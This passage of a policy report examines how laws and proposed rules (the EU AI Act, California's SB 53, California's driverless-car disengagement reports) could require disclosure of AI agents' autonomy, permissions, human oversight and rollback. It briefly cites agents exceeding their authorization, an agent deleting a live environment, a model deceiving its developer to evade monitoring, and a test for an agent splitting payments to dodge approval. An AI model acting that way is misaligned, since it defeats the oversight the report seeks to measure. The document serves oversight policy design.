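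Developers must report serious incidents without being asked. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report once it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

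If the Dublin agent scored applicants lower because of their age or ethnicity, the developer would probably have to report it as a breach of fundamental rights. If a software fault instead let the agent send 40 rejections before the recruiter had confirmed them, the agent would have exceeded its authorization and the promised safeguard would have failed. But this would probably not be a serious incident if the rejections were otherwise lawful.

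When the shop identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell first the developer and then the authorities. If it can't reach the developer, it has to make the report itself. The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* that getting no answer within 24 hours counts as being unable to reach the developer. The developer has to investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. This rule is valuable for agents because a quick change to an agent's instructions could make the failure impossible to reproduce.

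The European Commission published a draft reporting form and guidance in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers would update their reports every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports go to authorities, which must notify the Commission, but the Act does not require anyone to publish them.

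The authority that receives a report depends on who made the model. If the same company or group develops both the model and the agent, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developer in most cases. The Dublin agent runs on another company's model, so its developer would report to a national authority. The AI Office can order access to a system, inspect offices, copy records and appoint outside auditors. An investigator with these powers could discover that the recruiter had confirmed 1,700 rejections in 17 minutes, but only after something prompted an inquiry.

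The table shows who could obtain information about the Dublin agent if the new rules applied to it.

| Information | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|
| The instruction that a recruiter must confirm each rejection | Anyone, through the EU database |
| The shop's use of the agent | Applicants, because the shop must tell them |
| Known discrimination by the agent | A regulator, normally within 15 days |
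| The developer's technical documentation | A regulator that requests it |
| Logs of the agent's actions | The shop or developer, and a regulator that investigates |
| The share of recommendations that the recruiter changed | Possibly nobody, because neither company has to calculate it |

### California's SB 53

The hiring agent would create no duties for the shop or the software company under California's SB 53. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that the law applies to developers of the largest foundation models, which are general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses. It could cover the company whose model the agent runs on. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that developers with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties.

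A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, it must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. These documents cover the model and the developer's general approach to safety, so a customer could not learn from them whether the Dublin recruiter reads applications.

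The rules in California's *SB 53* that come closest to regulating agents in use cover developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this information public, but legislators removed that requirement.

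Autonomy is part of the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight. But the risk must be that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer whose staff routinely leave agents on auto-approve would not have to report that setting unless it affected the assessment of a risk on this scale.

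The incidents that developers must report are also severe. The definition that FindLaw reproduces from the law's whistleblower provisions, which differs slightly from the one for incident reports, has four parts:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changing or stealing them, with harm as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
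- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The fourth part of the definition does not require actual harm, but it excludes deception during tests designed to provoke deception. Many well-documented agent failures would probably not meet any part of the definition. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police caused no injury and did not deceive Anthropic. Kiro's deletion of a live Amazon environment physically harmed no one. These cases provide useful information about permissions and oversight, but SB 53 would let companies decide whether to disclose them.

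A developer has 15 days from discovering a qualifying incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what the report must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer could meet these requirements without stating what the agent was permitted to do, whether anyone approved its actions or whether the damage was reversible.

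California exempts the reports from its public-records law. State officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other agencies and the federal government, but the section reproduced by CounselStack requires them to consider trade secrets and security first. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* says the public will get an annual report with anonymised, combined information. Confidentiality may encourage developers to describe security weaknesses more frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing developers or checking whether a company's public account matches what it told the state.

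SB 53 does not require independent audits either. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required them annually from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but legislators dropped the requirement before the bill became law. The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, so they would have provided information about agents only if a developer's protocol included commitments about agents.

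### Other states and voluntary frameworks

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers large developers of frontier models. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Like California's law, both target the companies that make the most powerful models, so they would not cover the small company behind the hiring agent.

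Other government work on agents is guidance and doesn't require companies to report anything. The US federal framework for testing models before release is voluntary, and so are the standards for agents that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses agents more directly, recommends limiting what they can access and deciding in advance which actions need human approval. A company can follow this advice without telling anyone how often its staff approve actions or what its agents do alone.

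### Four things a company might have to report

The table compares what companies must report about exercised autonomy, permissions, human oversight and rollback. Of the rules listed, only the EU's rules for high-risk AI would make public a description of human oversight for a particular product.

| Regime | Exercised autonomy | Permissions | Human oversight | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (law; from December 2027 for hiring) | No measurement required; regulators can investigate logs | No public list; technical documentation covers connections to other software | Planned measures public for most uses; actual practice reported mainly by public bodies | Design must allow people to stop the system and reverse outputs; no test results required |
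| EU AI Act, other agents that interact with people (law; since August 2026) | No | No | No; people must only be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI | No |
| California's SB 53 (law; since January 2026) | No | No | Only as part of managing catastrophic risk | No |
| US federal testing, NIST standards and Singapore's framework (voluntary) | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |

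## What should a reporting rule for agents ask for?

None of these laws makes a company count how much of an agent's work people do. The closest precedent is California's rule for driverless cars. From 2014 until 2026, the state made companies that tested them on public roads report when the self-driving system failed or a safety driver had to take over. A rule for agents would face the same two problems of deciding what to count and getting companies to disclose it.

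### California's disengagement reports

The regulator, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), called these events disengagements. A disengagement occurred when the car left autonomous mode because it had detected a failure, or when safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control". Once a year, each company reported its disengagements, their causes and the miles its cars had driven in autonomous mode.

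*Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the DMV did not clearly define "immediate" or "safe operation". Companies therefore had some freedom to decide which takeovers counted, and some left out those they thought unnecessary, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles and their drivers take over 50 times. The first reports all 50. The second decides from the recordings that 40 were unnecessary and reports only ten, so its cars look five times as good. The takeover rate can also fall because drivers come to trust a car more, even if its software hasn't changed.

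*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that companies also chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies. A company that tested on quiet roads would therefore probably have had fewer disengagements. The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

The reports left out most commercial driving, because companies did not have to report disengagements for cars operating under deployment permits. The last set, which the California DMV announced in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covered about 9 million test miles over 12 months, while the robotaxi company Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week across the United States. The earliest events were also almost 15 months old by the time the data were published.

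In April 2026, the DMV replaced disengagements with narrower measures. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists these as total miles, system failures, hard braking during tests, and "immobilizations". An immobilization is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it, on the spot or remotely. All but the braking reports also apply to cars in commercial service. This is an improvement because the DMV had previously learned of immobilizations only from social media and the news.

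However, none of these measures counts how often a remote worker advises a car that then drives on. For example, Waymo (2026) told another regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area affected by a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. In over 96% of these cases, the car later drove on by itself. The rest ended in a retrieval, and only those in a traffic lane would count as immobilizations, so a count of immobilizations would include fewer than 64 of the 1,593 stops.

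Waymo objects that the larger number includes ordinary traffic delays. The commission's definition covers stops where the car "cannot proceed" without outside help, and Waymo says it can't always tell whether help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. This is a fair criticism. A rule for agents should instead count the help people gave, which a log can record, and let the company explain separately which help it thinks was unnecessary.

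### Remote help and trade secrets

Figures on remote help are hard to interpret even when companies publish them. In November 2023, The New York Times, as quoted by Nexa (2023), reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The company then told CNBC that a session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo.

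The two figures from Cruise seem very different but are compatible. At an assumed average speed of 12 miles per hour, a car takes 22.5 minutes to cover 4.5 miles. If it receives help for 3% of that time, each session lasts about 40 seconds. Not every session involves human help, however. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* quotes Vogt as saying that cars often opened sessions before it was clear they needed help, and resolved many before a person looked.

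The staffing figures differ even more. Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. For 200 cars, that is 10 to 13 assistants, while 1.5 workers per car is 300 people. The larger figure presumably includes everyone who supported the cars, so a reporting rule has to specify which jobs and shifts to count.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff helped their cars. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The inquiry did find that about half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines and that Tesla's can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. The report also cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

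Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) states that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provides over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so they can give at most about 106 seconds of help per ride on average. Staffing figures can't replace a count of interventions, because the same staff could be answering five ten-second requests on every ride, or one 30-second request on every other ride and waiting the rest of the time.

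The companies gave different reasons for withholding that count. In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued, in a letter published with Aurora's, that companies measure assistance differently, so the numbers could mislead. That is a much better reason to set a standard definition than to publish nothing.

Waymo said in its letter that the figures were trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress and plans for growth. This is plausible for a breakdown by city and hour but less so for one annual figure, especially as Waymo volunteered that requests per mile had fallen. A rule could require companies to publish the annual figure and file the breakdown confidentially.

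Outsiders can also check a company's practices without publishing its data. In 2025, Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance. The audit included a visit of several days to one of Waymo's centres and examined training and whether staff advised cars or drove them. Waymo's summary of the audit does not include how often staff helped. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has said he will introduce a bill with reporting requirements for remote assistance.

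### Certificates, identifiers and logs

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate of maximum autonomy for AI agents. To get one, a developer would submit a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-based argument that the agent behaves at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier could be a government agency, a non-profit such as METR or a company. It would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata before working with the agent.

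Suppose a developer wants its refund agent certified at L4 because a clerk has to approve any refund above £50. The certifier could request a £60 refund, then check whether the agent avoids the approval by making two payments of £30.

A certificate would help with claims about safeguards more than with claims about automation. It states an agent's maximum level of autonomy, so an agent certified at L5 could still depend on people for half its work. A low level doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Feng and colleagues point out that if an L4 agent can earn money once its user clicks "approve", its risks may be similar to those of an L5 agent that earns money on its own.

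*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers measures for tracking agents in use. An agent identifier would help people who encounter an agent find out what it is and who is responsible for it. Real-time monitoring would check for problems while the agent acts, and activity logs would let investigators reconstruct events. If the GitHub agent MJ Rathbun had carried an identifier linked to its owner, Scott Shambaugh could have complained to the owner as soon as the hostile post appeared.

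These measures are hardest to enforce when people run agents on their own machines, because an owner can remove the identifier or switch off the log. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but whoever issued the identifiers would have considerable power over who could use an agent. Logs also create a privacy problem, since the log of a shop's refund agent holds customers' addresses and photos. A reporting rule can avoid most of this by asking for totals. The shop would keep the log for a fixed period, and an auditor would read a random sample in confidence.

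An identifier could also point to an entry in a public register. The EU's database will have such entries for high-risk systems, but they will cover only planned oversight. An agent's entry could combine a fixed part, the "agent card" that practitioners have asked for, with regular reports from the company on what the agent and its overseers did.

### A one-page report for the refund agent

The online shop would have to report on use, because only the shop knows what its clerks do. The agent's developer would supply the results of standard tests and disclose any work by its own contractors. Both would report to a regulator, which would appoint an auditor to check the figures. The public version for one quarter might look like this:

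| Item | July to September |
|---|---|
| Version | 4.1 until 14 August, then 4.2, which uses a newer model |
| Permissions | Can look up the order in the request, email that customer and pay small refunds; larger refunds need a clerk's approval; cannot close accounts |
| Definition of intervention | Anything a person other than the customer does to make, approve, change or correct a decision on a request, whoever employs that person, until 30 days after settlement |
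| Requests received | 12,000, excluding 310 tests by the shop's staff |
| Finished without a person | 4,800 (40%): 36% with version 4.1 and 44% with version 4.2 |
| Finished with a person | 1,200 went straight to staff; the agent referred 1,800 to staff; clerks approved or changed 1,500; the developer's contractors judged the photo in 2,400; staff corrected 300 afterwards |
| Oversight staffing | Two clerks from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and none overnight; median of 25 seconds per approval; longest wait 12 hours; clerks caught 42 of 60 planted errors |
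| Stop test | 30 trials; the last payment left up to 45 seconds after the order, and at most three payments left late |
| Rollback test | Restored all 200 altered records and kept 12 later edits by staff; recalled none of 40 emails; cancelled 4 of 10 payments |
| Auditor's checks | Recalculated the totals from the log; compared them with payroll, contractors' invoices and the payment company's records |

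To keep the sums simple, no request falls into two of the groups that involved a person.

The definition of intervention covers employees of any company because Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. The report includes the longest wait because averages can hide a shortage of people. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent far more requests than usual, and some stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. One call from the city's dispatchers to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly. A shop could face the same shortage after a product recall, even if two clerks are enough on most days.

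The permissions entry deliberately leaves out the £50 limit, because fraudsters who saw it would know to claim £49. The regulator and the auditor would see the exact limit, while customers would learn only that small refunds go out without approval. The same approach would work for details of security tools and login systems.

Confidential filing makes it harder for the public to check the regulator's conclusions, just as Anthropic's redactions limited what readers could learn from METR's November assessment. The company should therefore have to list each item it withholds and give a reason. Readers would then know that the public version is incomplete, without seeing the withheld information.

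### How a vague rule would let the shop mislead

If the rule asked only for "the percentage of tasks the agent completes autonomously", the shop could choose what to leave out, and each omission would raise its figure for the same quarter.

| What the shop leaves out, in addition to the items above | Calculation | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,800 / 12,000 | 40% |
| Requests that went straight to staff | 4,800 / 10,800 | 44% |
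| Requests that the agent referred to staff | 4,800 / 9,000 | 53% |
| Work by the developer's contractors | 7,200 / 9,000 | 80% |
| Corrections after settlement | 7,500 / 9,000 | 83% |
| Approvals where the clerk changed nothing (1,440 of the 1,500) | 8,940 / 9,000 | 99% |

The shop could defend several of these choices, for example by saying that a request the agent never received isn't one of the agent's tasks. But a customer who read "99% autonomous" would not guess that people had worked on 60% of all requests.

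Vague questions about safeguards would allow misleading answers. "Trained staff oversee the agent" would be true even if no clerk were on duty some nights. "Staff can stop the agent at any time" would be true even if three more payments went out after someone pressed the stop button. "Actions can be reversed" would be true of changes to records but not of sent emails. Asking for counts from a specified test would make such answers much harder to give.

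An audit would not fix a badly worded rule. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a highly independent audit of the wrong question produces only "well-attested irrelevance". Here, an auditor could correctly confirm that 8,940 divided by 9,000 is 99%. Their requirement that records include a statement of what they cover would help somewhat, because an auditor could not take a log that omitted the contractors' system as evidence that nobody had helped.

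### Small companies and frequent updates

Auditing takes proportionally more work for small companies, because a sample's precision depends mostly on the number of requests checked, not on the size of the business. Checking 300 of the shop's 12,000 requests at five minutes each would take an auditor 25 hours. A shop with only 600 requests would need a sample of about 200 for the same precision, a third of its total.

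The usual way to spare small companies from reporting is to exempt those below a threshold. For a related rule, the California Public Utilities Commission has asked whether small carriers should have to file plans for telling passengers about driver-assistance features, and where to set the limit. For agents, it would be better to base the threshold on how many people an agent's decisions affect, or how much money it can move without approval, than on the company's revenue. A company with ten employees can run an agent that rejects thousands of job applicants, while a large one may use an agent only to book meeting rooms.

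Small companies could also rely on the agent developer's tests. If 500 shops use the same refund agent with its default settings, the developer can test the stop button once and give all of them the results. A shop would need its own test only if it had changed something relevant, such as connecting a different payment system. It would still have to count its own interventions, but the developer could build a counter into the software.

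Frequent updates are harder to handle. An annual report on an agent that changes every month would mostly describe versions no longer in use, and a full inspection before each update would delay urgent repairs. Feng and colleagues would let certifiers renew a certificate faster after a minor update. A reporting rule could go further and separate notice from testing. The shop would notify the regulator on the day it switched off approvals, raised a payment limit or added a tool, and would submit new test results within a month. Software could send these notices automatically, with attestation to show which settings were running.

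### When the figures become targets

If customers treat 40% as a bad score, the shop has a reason to raise it without improving the agent. It could instruct the agent to refer 600 requests to staff instead of 1,800. If the agent then settled the other 1,200 alone, the share finished without a person would rise to 50%, but many of those decisions might be wrong. If regulators rewarded human involvement instead, the shop could add an approval screen that clerks click through without reading.

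The rule should therefore not set a target for autonomy, and it should require companies to publish results that would get worse if they manipulated the rate. For the shop, these would include the share of wrong refunds in a random sample of all requests, and the share of planted errors that clerks caught. The auditor should choose both the requests and the planted errors, since the shop could otherwise pick easy ones. The shop would still have an incentive to cheat, but it would have to manipulate several measures at once, including some it doesn't control.

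Regulators will sometimes have to replace a measure that companies have learned to exploit. But figures from before and after the change won't be comparable, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* notes about California's new rules. Collecting both the old and new measures for a year would show how much of any apparent improvement came from the new definition.

Penalties also affect whether companies report honestly. Until 2026, the DMV's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a company's permit, and according to the California State Assembly, it acted against only two companies. One was Cruise, which lost its permit after claims that it had misrepresented a crash by pausing a video before its car dragged a pedestrian. The DMV can now also reduce a company's fleet or hours, or require a driver in the car. A regulator of agents would need similar intermediate powers, such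 as requiring a clerk to approve every refund until the agent passed a new stop test. It should also be able to penalise misleading omissions, because the shop's 99% figure would mislead even though every number in it was accurate.
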